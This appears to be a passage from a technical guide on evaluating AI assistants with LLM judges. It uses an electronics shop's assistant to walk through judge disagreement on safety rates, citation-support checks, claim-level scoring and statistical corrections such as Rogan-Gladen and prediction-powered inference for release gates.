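Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, on about 7.1 million answers. The judges' verdicts agreed closely on refusals of harmless requests, with a kappa of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.99 between the resulting rates. The correlation for harmful help was only 0.36. Most of the disagreement concerned partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that opened with a safety warning.

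One model's rate of harmful help was 0.11% when judged by Llama and 1.12% when judged by Qwen. The model would easily pass a 95% threshold at either rate, but over 10,000 toxic prompts the rates amount to 11 and 112 harmful answers. A human check of 50 disputed cases doesn't settle which judge was right, because the human labels reportedly matched Llama's verdicts in 47 cases and Qwen's in 41. Those counts are impossible if the two judges disagreed on all 50.

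Similar totals can also come from different sets of failures, as they did when Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek agreed on 90% of 400 answers and gave pass rates of 84.5% and 87.8%. But the DeepSeek judge failed only 36 of the 62 answers that Llama Guard failed, along with 13 that Llama Guard passed.

Sometimes the choice of judge makes little difference. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested a filter that blocks harmful requests before a model answers them. Three alternative judges agreed with the original on 85% to 91% of 467 answers. The measured rate of harmful help stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% under all four judges, so the filter was found to work whichever one was used. The filter blocked most of the requests,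 which left little for the judges to disagree about. A gate requiring a 95% harmless rate would have passed under all four, but at 97.5% the decision would have depended on the judge.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* handles its evaluators' errors by grading each system against a fixed reference, and it advises against treating the absolute rates as precise. Comparing builds this way won't cancel the judge's errors if the new build answers in a different style. For example, a build that starts explaining its refusals could trigger more of the false alarms that Lin and colleagues found and look less safe than the build it replaces.

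### What a pass rate supports when most prompts are mild

The shop's customers mostly ask about returns and batteries, so its judge should have fewer confusing answers to score than the judges in these studies. But mild prompts also produce few harmful replies, so false alarms can outnumber real failures.

Suppose the shop runs 500 mild safety cases and the assistant gives five harmful replies. A judge that fails 2% of safe replies and passes 10% of harmful ones would raise about ten false alarms and catch four or five of the harmful replies, so the pass rate would be about 97%. If the next build gives 15 harmful replies, three times as many, the pass rate would fall only to about 95.4%, which still clears a 95% threshold.

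Reading the failed replies solves most of this problem. The old build would have about 14 and the new one about 23, and a person could confirm that four or five of the old build's were harmful, compared with 13 or 14 of the new one's. That difference is much easier to see than a drop of less than two points in the pass rate.

If the team reads only the replies that the judge failed, it won't find the harmful ones that the judge passed. A mild test suite also contains too few harmful replies to measure how often the judge misses them. The team can write some, such as a reply that gives out another customer's address, and count how many the judge passes. Invented replies are probably more blatant than real harmful replies, so this test is likely to underestimate how often the judge misses real ones.

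If the judge does well on those replies and people have checked its failures, a high pass rate is reasonable evidence that the build rarely gives overtly harmful answers to ordinary questions like those in the suite. It is weak evidence about how the build responds to deliberate misuse, and about its financial or legal advice unless people have checked the judge on that topic. It also can't support a precise claim such as "98% safe". Even with a perfect judge, 50 clean results out of 50 would fall just short of showing 95% safety with 95% confidence.

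## Evidence: checking whether cited sources support an answer

A customer asks the electronics shop's assistant whether opened headphones can be returned. It replies, "Yes, you can return opened headphones within 14 days for a full refund", and links to the returns page. According to that page, the shop accepts them within 14 days but deducts a 15% hygiene fee. An automated check may or may not catch this mistake, depending on what it is designed to detect.

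### Four checks, each harder than the last

| Check | How a pipeline can run it | The headphones reply |
|---|---|---|
| A citation is present | Search the reply for a link | Pass |
| The source exists | Request the page and see whether it loads | Pass |
| The source is relevant | Ask a judge whether the page covers the topic | Pass |
| The source supports the claim | Ask a judge to compare the claim with the page | Fail, because of the fee |

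Maiorano's evidence coverage, the measure behind both rollbacks, stops at the first row.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, checked the citations in a long report covering 25 topics, after planting errors in about 60% of its claims. Of 624 claim-citation pairs, 98.4% had a working link and 79.3% had a relevant source, but only 18.4% had a source that supported the claim. The planted errors exaggerate the gap between relevance and support. For example, one edited claim called the Taylor series a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that defines Taylor series as infinite sums.

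The same failures occur when no one has planted them. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined Chinese legal research reports written by AI systems. One report cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that matched no legal source they could find. Another cited a real judgment for a view that the court had rejected, because the system had mistaken one party's argument for the ruling. A third cited a real article on revoking gifts as authority for an exception that the article doesn't contain. Li and colleagues therefore split support into two questions: whether the report describes the source correctly, and whether the source backs the point being made.

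A citation can pass all four checks and still point to a poor source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and found that 27.1% pointed to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Claim-level scoring, the method behind grounding scores, can give the headphones reply partial credit. It has four steps:

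1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Match each claim with a passage.
3. Label whether the passage supports the claim.
4. Average the labels.

RAGAS, a widely used open-source scoring framework, calculates its faithfulness score this way, using a language model as DeepEval does. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of it for the programming language R. The score for the same answer can change at every step of the calculation.

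The score depends on how the model splits a reply into claims. If it finds two claims in the headphones reply (returnable within 14 days, full refund), the score is 50%. If it treats "returnable" and "within 14 days" as separate claims, the score is 67%. If it grades the whole sentence pass or fail, the score is zero.

RAGAS compares each claim with all the text the application retrieved, so a claim that comes from the delivery page passes even if the reply links to the returns page. A citation check would fail it. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that cutting passages off at a fixed length raises the measured rate of unsupported citations several times over, because the supporting sentence may come after the cut. If only a source's title is available, the benchmark studied by Hwang, Naik and colleagues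 (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, lets the judge award half credit.

**Labelling.** Many claims are partly supported. Some scales give them half credit, while others force a choice between pass and fail.

A citation-support score depends on what it is averaged over. If an answer has one sentence fully supported by its citation, one half supported and one with no citation, it scores 75% averaged over citations but 50% averaged over sentences. A similar choice arises when combining scores from several answers. If one answer has a single unsupported claim and another has nine supported ones, the average is 50% over answers and 90% over claims.

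Averaging over citations also gives a high score to an application that cites nothing. Li and colleagues give a report with no citations a perfect trust score, and the legal assistant Farui had the highest trust score of the seven systems they compared despite providing almost no evidence. Li and colleagues therefore score the amount of evidence separately, and a gate needs to include a separate score for it too.

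### Judging from scratch and editing a model's label

People can also give different labels depending on how they are asked. TREC, a series of search-system evaluations run by NIST, tested this with 45 systems that answer questions with citations (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). Human assessors and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled whether each sentence's first citation gave it full, partial or no support. For some topics the assessors worked from scratch, and for others they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

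| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact match with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o says full support, assessor says none | 5.9% | 6.3% |

(The kappas are calculated from the published label counts.)

Thakur and colleagues suggest that assessors who see a label tend to keep it unless it is obviously wrong. The last row fits this explanation, since direct contradictions were equally common in both conditions and the extra agreement came from a drop in milder disagreements, many of them over partial support. But the two conditions used different topics, so some of the gap may be due to easier material. Even so, a team that asks people to correct its judge's verdicts will probably overestimate the judge's accuracy, so it is better for labellers to work without seeing them.

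GPT-4o scored support more leniently than the assessors did. With half credit for partial support, its from-scratch labels average 64%, compared with 53% for the assessors'. A gap that large would determine whether many releases pass, but it had less effect on how the systems ranked (rank correlation above 0.79).

The assessors weren't always right, however. Another person re-labelled 537 of the disagreements. In the disagreements on from-scratch topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. The assessors had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and had sometimes marked a claim as supported when the passage didn't mention it, perhaps because they knew it was true. GPT-4o's errors included ignoring the end of a sentence and labelling a claim partially supported when the passage only shared its theme. These are one person's judgments,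 and they cover only the disagreements, so they can't show how often GPT-4o and the assessor made the same mistake.

### Lenient and strict judges

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer judge, was also lenient when Hwang and colleagues tested it in the March 2026 study on reports that answer computer science questions. They first let experts choose which claims to check, but these didn't match the judge's choices. For a fairer comparison, 15 researchers then labelled 80 claims that the judge had also labelled. A claim counted as fully supported only if the cited sources backed every part of it.

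The researchers and the judge agreed on 69% of these decisions. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had found full support and the researcher hadn't, so the judge's rate of full support must have been about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing. The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing, and agreement rose to 75% without those claims.

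Leung and colleagues' July 2026 comparison found that judges erred more toward strictness than leniency. They tested eight judges, from GPT-OSS-120B to Claude Opus 4.6, which cost 49 times as much per decision. Opus had the highest kappa on whether the source supported the claim (0.70), and GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest (0.58). F1, which combines the share of supported claims a judge passes with the share of its passes that are correct, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the confidence intervals all overlapped. On this evidence, a team can't assume that a more expensive judge will check citations better.

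Two judges with nearly the same kappa can make opposite errors. The first row below is published, and the others can be calculated from the published scores.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims it fails | 18% | 47% |
| Unsupported claims it passes | 14% | 2% |
| Measured support rate (human-reviewed rate 18%) | 26% | 12% |

If 90% of an application's claims were supported, judges with these error rates would mark 75% and 48% of the claims as supported. Real answers contain fewer planted mistakes, so the error rates would probably differ, but a threshold set with one of these judges wouldn't suit the other.

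The study's labels also favour some of the judges. Six models proposed the labels, and a person then reviewed them. Two of the six were also tested as judges, and GPT-5-mini came first on relevance while Opus 4.6 came first on support. On the 378 decisions where the six models disagreed and the person had to settle the label, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Opus 4.6 on support.

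The choice of checker changed the results even more in Goo and colleagues' July 2026 study. They ran five checkers on the same answers from research assistants, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the checkers also labelled a sample of 300 cited sentences. When one of these flagged a citation as unsupported, another labelled it supported 60% to 80% of the time.

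The five also differed widely on 208 scientific claims with human labels:

| Checker | Supported claims it passes | Unsupported claims it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the 18% consists of good citations that strict checkers rejected. That is likely, but the table doesn't show how much of the 18% they make up. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims here but flagged no more than about 18% of the research assistants' citations, so its error rate on these claims did not hold for those citations.

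### Limiting missed errors without a better judge

The checkers differ mostly in how much support they require before counting a claim as supported. Goo and colleagues compared the three that give a numerical score and found that all three separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. They therefore kept the cheapest, AttrScore-3B, and adjusted its cut-off to limit how many unsupported citations it misses.

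The method, split conformal calibration, starts with $n$ citations that people have labelled unsupported. The checker gives each a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. The team sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the cut-off, where $\alpha$ is the share of unsupported citations it is willing to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. The pipeline then flags every citation that scores at or below the cut-off.

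With 49 labelled examples and $\alpha = 10\%$, the cut-off is the 45th score. The score of a new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions around the 49 labelled scores, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. With fewer than nine examples, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only way to guarantee 90% is to flag everything.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the checker is, but a worse checker has to flag more good citations to meet it. At the 90% target, the pipeline flagged about 3% of the citations from one research assistant and 6% from another, few enough for a person to read.

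The guarantee applies only to unsupported citations of the same kind as those used to set the cut-off. Goo and colleagues made their unsupported examples by pairing claims with other passages from the same paper, which were easy for the checker to reject. A cut-off that caught 90% of these examples caught only 37% of harder ones, in which the cited passage was on topic but people had judged that it didn't support the claim. Recalibrating on harder examples restores the guarantee but flags more citations. The electronics shop would therefore need examples drawn from its assistant's real mistakes, like the hygiene fee, because a cut-off based on replies paired with random policy pages would miss too many unsupported replies.

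### Why some studies report a kappa of 0.8

Two studies from 2026 found much better agreement than Farinas and colleagues, whose judge had a kappa of 0.40 for groundedness. In July, Li and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.82 between an unnamed judge and a legal expert over 837 judgements. Some of these judgements were only about whether a source exists, which is largely a database search, but kappa was still 0.80 to 0.92 on the harder questions of what the source says and whether it supports the point. In May, Seo and colleagues reported kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between GPT-4o mini and the majority of three people, on five labelling tasks with 200 examples each.

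Rehman and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the judge. They had two people check the statements it extracted from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Its faithfulness judgments matched theirs on 90% to 93% of the statements, but kappa was only −0.01 to 0.30. Kappa between the two people was 0.60 to 0.75.

The mix of labels explains much of this difference. Nearly all of Rehman and colleagues' statements were supported, so kappa depended on the few that weren't. On the policy brief, the judge and each person disagreed on about 12 of 175 statements, and a kappa near zero means that they hardly ever flagged the same statement. Seo and colleagues chose their examples to cover the different categories, and most of their citations were either fully supported or entirely made up, at least according to the judge, which leaves few borderline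 cases. Only one of their five tasks was about support, while the other four involved sorting questions and sources into types, and recognising a personal blog is easier than noticing a missing fee.

Li and colleagues' result owes more to how the labels were prepared. Their expert helped write the labelling rules, and the team used expert feedback to refine the judge's prompts before the test. The judge matched this expert more closely (0.84) than a second expert did (0.73) on whether a report described a statute correctly. Such high agreement means that the judge follows the team's rules, which is what a gate requires, but another lawyer might disagree with those rules.

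### When RAGAS faults every answer

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how models answer when the reference material covers only part of the question, a common situation for support assistants. In this November 2026 pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered three-part questions about subjects such as visas and university admissions. A correct response answered the covered parts and made no claims about the rest.

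Mohammadi labelled 20 answers by hand and found five with no unsupported claims. RAGAS, with Haiku as its judge, scored all 20 below 1, and no cut-off separated those five from the other 15. It counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The electronics shop's assistant would likewise lose points for saying that it couldn't find a warranty term, and a developer could raise its score by removing that statement.

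A custom judge that gave a separate verdict for each part of the question did better, agreeing with Mohammadi on 19 of the 20. It had more trouble with answers that overstated the source, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into "no". When Mohammadi added a verdict for parts that were covered but included an unsupported addition, kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.45. With clearer rules, kappa was 0.52 with Haiku as the judge and 0.61 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mohammadi, who wrote the rules and was the only labeller, also found some of these cases hard.

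Changing the judge also changed which model looked better. When the models had no instruction to keep to the material and Haiku was the judge, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama (95% confidence interval 1 to 19). When Sonnet judged the same answers, Haiku was 2 points behind (−11 to 8), no clear difference. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also more lenient than Sonnet towards both models, and the two effects can't be separated with these data. The original lead was barely significant, so a small change was enough to remove it.

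Other comparisons have produced the same ranking with a different judge. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, October 2026) used RAGAS with GPT-5.1 to compare four designs for an application that answers from retrieved documents. Replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the faithfulness scores but not the order of the designs. On 220 individual examples, a third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with GPT-5.1 only moderately (a kappa of 0.35).

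## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true pass rate from the reported one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

### From the reported rate to the true one

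Every reported pass is either a good answer that the judge rightly passed or a bad one that it wrongly passed. If the true pass rate is $t$, the judge will on average report

$$r = t \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-t)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose the electronics shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, as in Lee and colleagues' main example. A build with a true pass rate of 90% scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 84%. A build with a true pass rate of 70% scores 72%. The team therefore sees a 12-point drop when the true drop is 20 points.

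Solving the equation for $t$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$t = \frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

A raw score of 80% becomes $(0.8 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6$, or about 83%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. An imperfect judge multiplies every difference in pass rate between builds by J. With a J of 0.6, a gate that allows the raw score to fall by five points allows a true fall of about eight. A real regression from 90% to 85% lowers the raw score by three points, or six replies in 200, and an unchanged build can easily fall that far by chance. Correcting the scores doesn't make the regression easier to detect, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges the noise as much as the fall.

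The judge's errors cause a different problem when a build must meet a fixed threshold. This judge gives an average score of 30% to a build whose answers are all bad and 90% to one whose answers are all good, so it overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above 75%. The shop's 90% threshold for task success would therefore hold back a perfect build nearly half the time.

The correction can also give impossible results. A raw score of 92% becomes 103%, which Lee and colleagues' method reduces to 100%. On a suite of 200 cases, a single score above 100% could be due to chance. If such scores recur, the judge's measured error rates probably don't apply to the current build's answers.

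### How many labels the correction needs

The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The corrected score therefore has three sources of uncertainty: the limited number of cases in the suite, the limited number of bad answers in the calibration set, and the limited number of good ones. Its variance is approximately

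$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases in the suite, $q_0$ is the specificity measured on $m_0$ bad answers, and $q_1$ is the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ good ones. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make it more reliable when there are few labels.

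Suppose the shop's raw score is 80% on 200 cases, and its calibration set has 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The corrected score is 83%, give or take 13 points. Even with unlimited test cases, the margin would be 8.5 points, because that uncertainty comes from the calibration set, and only more labeled answers can reduce it.

In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, with the same judge and an unlimited suite, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. But the raw score there is 30%, the lowest this judge gives on average, so the corrected score is zero. The interval is short partly because its lower half falls below zero and is cut off. With a raw score of 80%, the variance formula gives about 580 labels for the same width.

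The best mix of labels depends on the score. When the judge is fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues' approximate rule is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

They suggest first labelling about ten bad answers and ten good ones to get rough error rates, then using the rule to divide the remaining labels. At a raw score of 80%, 200 labels should be split into about 60 for bad answers and 140 for good ones, which reduces the uncertainty from 8.5 points to 7.6. At a raw score of 50%, the split should be 127 for bad answers and 73 for good ones.

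For a build with a true pass rate of 83%, a simple random sample of 200 replies would contain about 33 bad ones and do almost as well (7.7 points). A team that only wants the pass rate doesn't need to search for bad replies, but a team that wants to know whether the judge would catch a particular kind of failure does.

Mistakes in the human labels also distort the correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated error rates then measure the judge's agreement with the labellers, not with the truth. Suppose people mislabel 5% of both good and bad answers in a set of 900 good and 100 bad. They label 140 answers bad, but 45 of those are good, and the judge rightly passes most of the 45. The judge's specificity therefore appears to be 51% instead of 70%. Correcting with these error rates would make the fall from 90% to 70% look like a fall from 86%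 to 56%.

A team can also leave the raw score uncorrected and adjust the gate's threshold instead, as *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes. With the shop's judge, a true pass rate of 80% corresponds to a raw score of 78%. The method adds a margin to that score for uncertainty in both the suite and the calibration set. With 200 cases and 100 labels of each kind, the build would need a raw score of about 84% for the shop to be 95% confident that its true pass rate is above 80%.

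### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's pass rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The team labels a random sample of the current build's answers, measures the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, and adjusts the judge's score on the rest of the suite by that gap. If people pass 100 of 120 sampled answers and the judge passes 96, the judge's pass rate is 3.3 points too low, so a raw score of 80% on the rest of the suite becomes 83.3%.

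A refined version called PPI++ also decides how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat t = \bar y + \lambda\,(r - r_{\text{cal}})$$

$\bar y$ is the share of labelled answers that people passed, $r_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the same answers that the judge passed, and $r$ is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers. If the labelled sample is easier than the rest of the suite, the judge will usually score it higher, and the second term adjusts for that. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, while $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge's scores. The method uses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. For the shop's judge, this $\lambda$ is about 0.52 when the suite is very large.

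The table compares the methods for a build with a true pass rate of 83%, using 200 random labels and an unlimited suite.

| Method | 95% uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±7.7 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.2 points |
| PPI | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels, and ordinary PPI is barely better.

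Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen if the calibration and test answers come from the same source. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. With 10% of the votes used as labels, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

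PPI++ clearly beat the other two methods, but the judges' scores may not have helped. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula would give an interval about 25 points wide from those labels alone. The judges were weak at this task, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its wider intervals, because PPI becomes biased when the true pass rate changes between calibration and testing. Suppose the shop reuses its 120 labels from the old build, and the new build's true pass rate is 70% while the judge's pass rate is 72%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 70%, but PPI gives 75% because it adds the gap between people's and the judge's pass rates on the old build. PPI++ gives 79% because it relies partly on people's pass rate for the old build.

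Lee and colleagues' argument applies to reused labels. If the shop labels a fresh sample from the new build, PPI++ has no such bias and is more precise. The main reason to accept Rogan-Gladen's wider intervals is that reusing labels saves labeling work, but reuse works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on the new build as on the old one.

### Two builds and one calibration set

That assumption can fail even when the judge and the questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a new version may write in a style that the judge responds to differently. An anchor set of old answers can't reveal this.

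Suppose the shop measured its judge's error rates on the old build and is now comparing that build with two possible replacements. The first writes more confidently, so the judge catches fewer of its mistakes. The second is as good as the old build but terser, so the judge wrongly fails more of its good answers.

| | Old build | Confident build | Terse build |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 90% | 80% | 90% |
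| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Raw score | 84% | 84% | 79.5% |
| Score corrected with the old build's error rates | 90% | 90% | 82.5% |

The shared calibration hides the confident build's ten-point regression and makes the terse build appear to regress by 7.5 points when it did not regress. The terse build's raw score fell by only 4.5 points, so the correction increases the error.

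Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error in May 2026. If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the new build's sensitivity and specificity minus the old build's, the new build's corrected score is wrong by

$$\frac{t\,\Delta q_1 - (1-t)\,\Delta q_0}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

For the terse build, this is $0.9 \times (-0.05)/0.6$, or −7.5 points. Because the formula divides by J, a weak judge magnifies even a small mismatch. Switching to PPI doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that any unbiased form of PPI++ with shared calibration turns into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

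Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final choice. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with error rates measured on Qwen's answers put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

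PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14 to 15 points. The judge's J on Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, so its verdicts gave any correction method little information.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share calibration, but sharing can still cause errors when the difference is small. On mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero and the models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

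Two builds of one application may be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, which are unrelated models. In September 2026, Li tested a case closer to a release decision in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, using 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions on 250 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged each patch, and Li compared their verdicts with unit test results. The difference between versions in the raw scores was off by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version increased the average error to 19.5 points.

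The judges were weak enough to explain much of this. Gemini typically passed 66% of the failed patches and failed 10% of the successful ones, which gives a J of about 0.25, so the correction multiplied any mismatch by about four. The mismatches were also large. GPT-6 Sol passed 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's, and the judges generally passed a larger share of failed patches from stronger agents.

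Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the tests, because some SWE-bench tests reject correct solutions, and a patch that fails the tests is more likely to be correct if it comes from a strong agent. Li treats the tests as a reference rather than the truth, and human review of the patches is still pending. But even if some of the judges' apparent errors were correct verdicts, the old version's error rates predicted the new version's test results poorly.

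### When correction is not worth doing

The first alternative is to spend the same effort on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than that, assuming an unlimited suite and plenty of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. Most release candidates have pass rates near or above the top of those ranges. With the shop's judge, human labels alone are more precise at every pass rate.

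Seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, all failed to meet this standard on one set of human preferences, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another. If the suite has only 200 cases and the team can collect 200 labels, the team can simply label the whole run.

PPI++ is useful more often, but a poor judge still saves little human labeling. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests squaring the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, PPI is worthwhile if the result is at least 0.4, and the judge is too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The shop's judge is in between, at 0.31, which makes 200 labels about as informative as 290 would be without the judge. Arawjo's software does not make the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

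A corrected average can be accurate even when the judge is poor at scoring individual answers. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) calibrated judges' scores against workers' ratings and removed almost all the error in the overall acceptance rate. A constant fitted to the workers' ratings, without using the judge's scores, did about as well. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so they would have been little help in finding the bad answers.

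Correction can make the answer less reliable if a team only wants to know which build is better. Lee and colleagues ranked six models with GPT-4.1 as the judge and estimated the corrections from 10% of the human votes. The raw scores reproduced the human ranking in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the correction added noise to a ranking that was already mostly right. With 40% of the votes, the corrected scores did better than the raw ones (75% against 61%). When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, the raw scores never reproduced the human ranking, while scores corrected with 10% of the votes did so in 37% of trials.

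For a close release decision, Li recommends having people label both builds' answers to the same sample of tasks and using PPI++ on the differences. This avoids shared calibration, but the judge adds little precision. With 80 labelled tasks, using the judge narrowed the confidence interval by only 5% compared with using the labels alone, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few real differences to detect, and its errors can easily obscure them.

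## Choosing thresholds, numbers of runs and decision rules for a gate

Even with a perfect judge, a gate can fail a good build or pass a bad one, because the pass rate it compares with the threshold depends on which tests the team wrote and how the application happened to answer them. The team can't eliminate these errors, but it can choose the number of tests, the number of runs and the rule that turns scores into a decision.

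### The two parts of the variance

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a build passes test $i$. Over $n$ tests and $k$ runs, the variance of the pass rate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nk}$$

where the bar means the average over tests. The first part comes from differences between tests, and more runs don't reduce it. The second comes from variation within each test, and either more tests or more runs will reduce it.

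Suppose a suite has 100 tests. A build always passes 80 of them and passes each of the other 20 half the time, so its true pass rate is 90%. Each unstable test adds 0.25 to the variance of the number of passes, for a total of 5, so a single run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2 percentage points. Two runs of this unchanged build differ by three points or more 43% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues measured smaller spreads (0.7 to 1.8 points), but their suite was five times as large.

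If the team wants to know how the build would do on similar questions outside the suite, both parts count. The table gives the standard deviation of each in percentage points. The combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the columns don't simply add up.

| | Between tests | Within tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests, one run | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 tests, five runs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
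| 500 tests, one run | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The last two rows use the same number of attempts, but 500 different tests give a much better estimate than 100 tests repeated five times. The statistical models that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe in their report for NIST can estimate the parts and the difficulty of each question from real results.

### Comparing builds test by test

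When the old and new builds run on the same tests, any luck in how easy or hard those tests are affects both scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. If two equally good builds each run once on separate suites of 100 tests, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, compared with 3.2 points on a shared suite. Repetition reduces only the variation between runs of the same test, so five runs of each build lower the standard deviation to 3.2 points on separate suites and 1.4 points on a shared suite. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing outcomes item by item for this reason.

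The cancellation is complete only for the questions in the suite. If a new build does better on some kinds of question and worse on others, the estimate of its effect on customers still depends on which kinds the suite contains.

Keeping the result of every test also helps in choosing which failures to rerun. Suppose the new build scores 88%, and two of its failures are on tests that the old build passed in all of its last ten runs. The two-point drop means little by itself. Running those two tests ten more times each takes only 20 attempts, a fifth of a full run, and will usually show whether the new build broke them.

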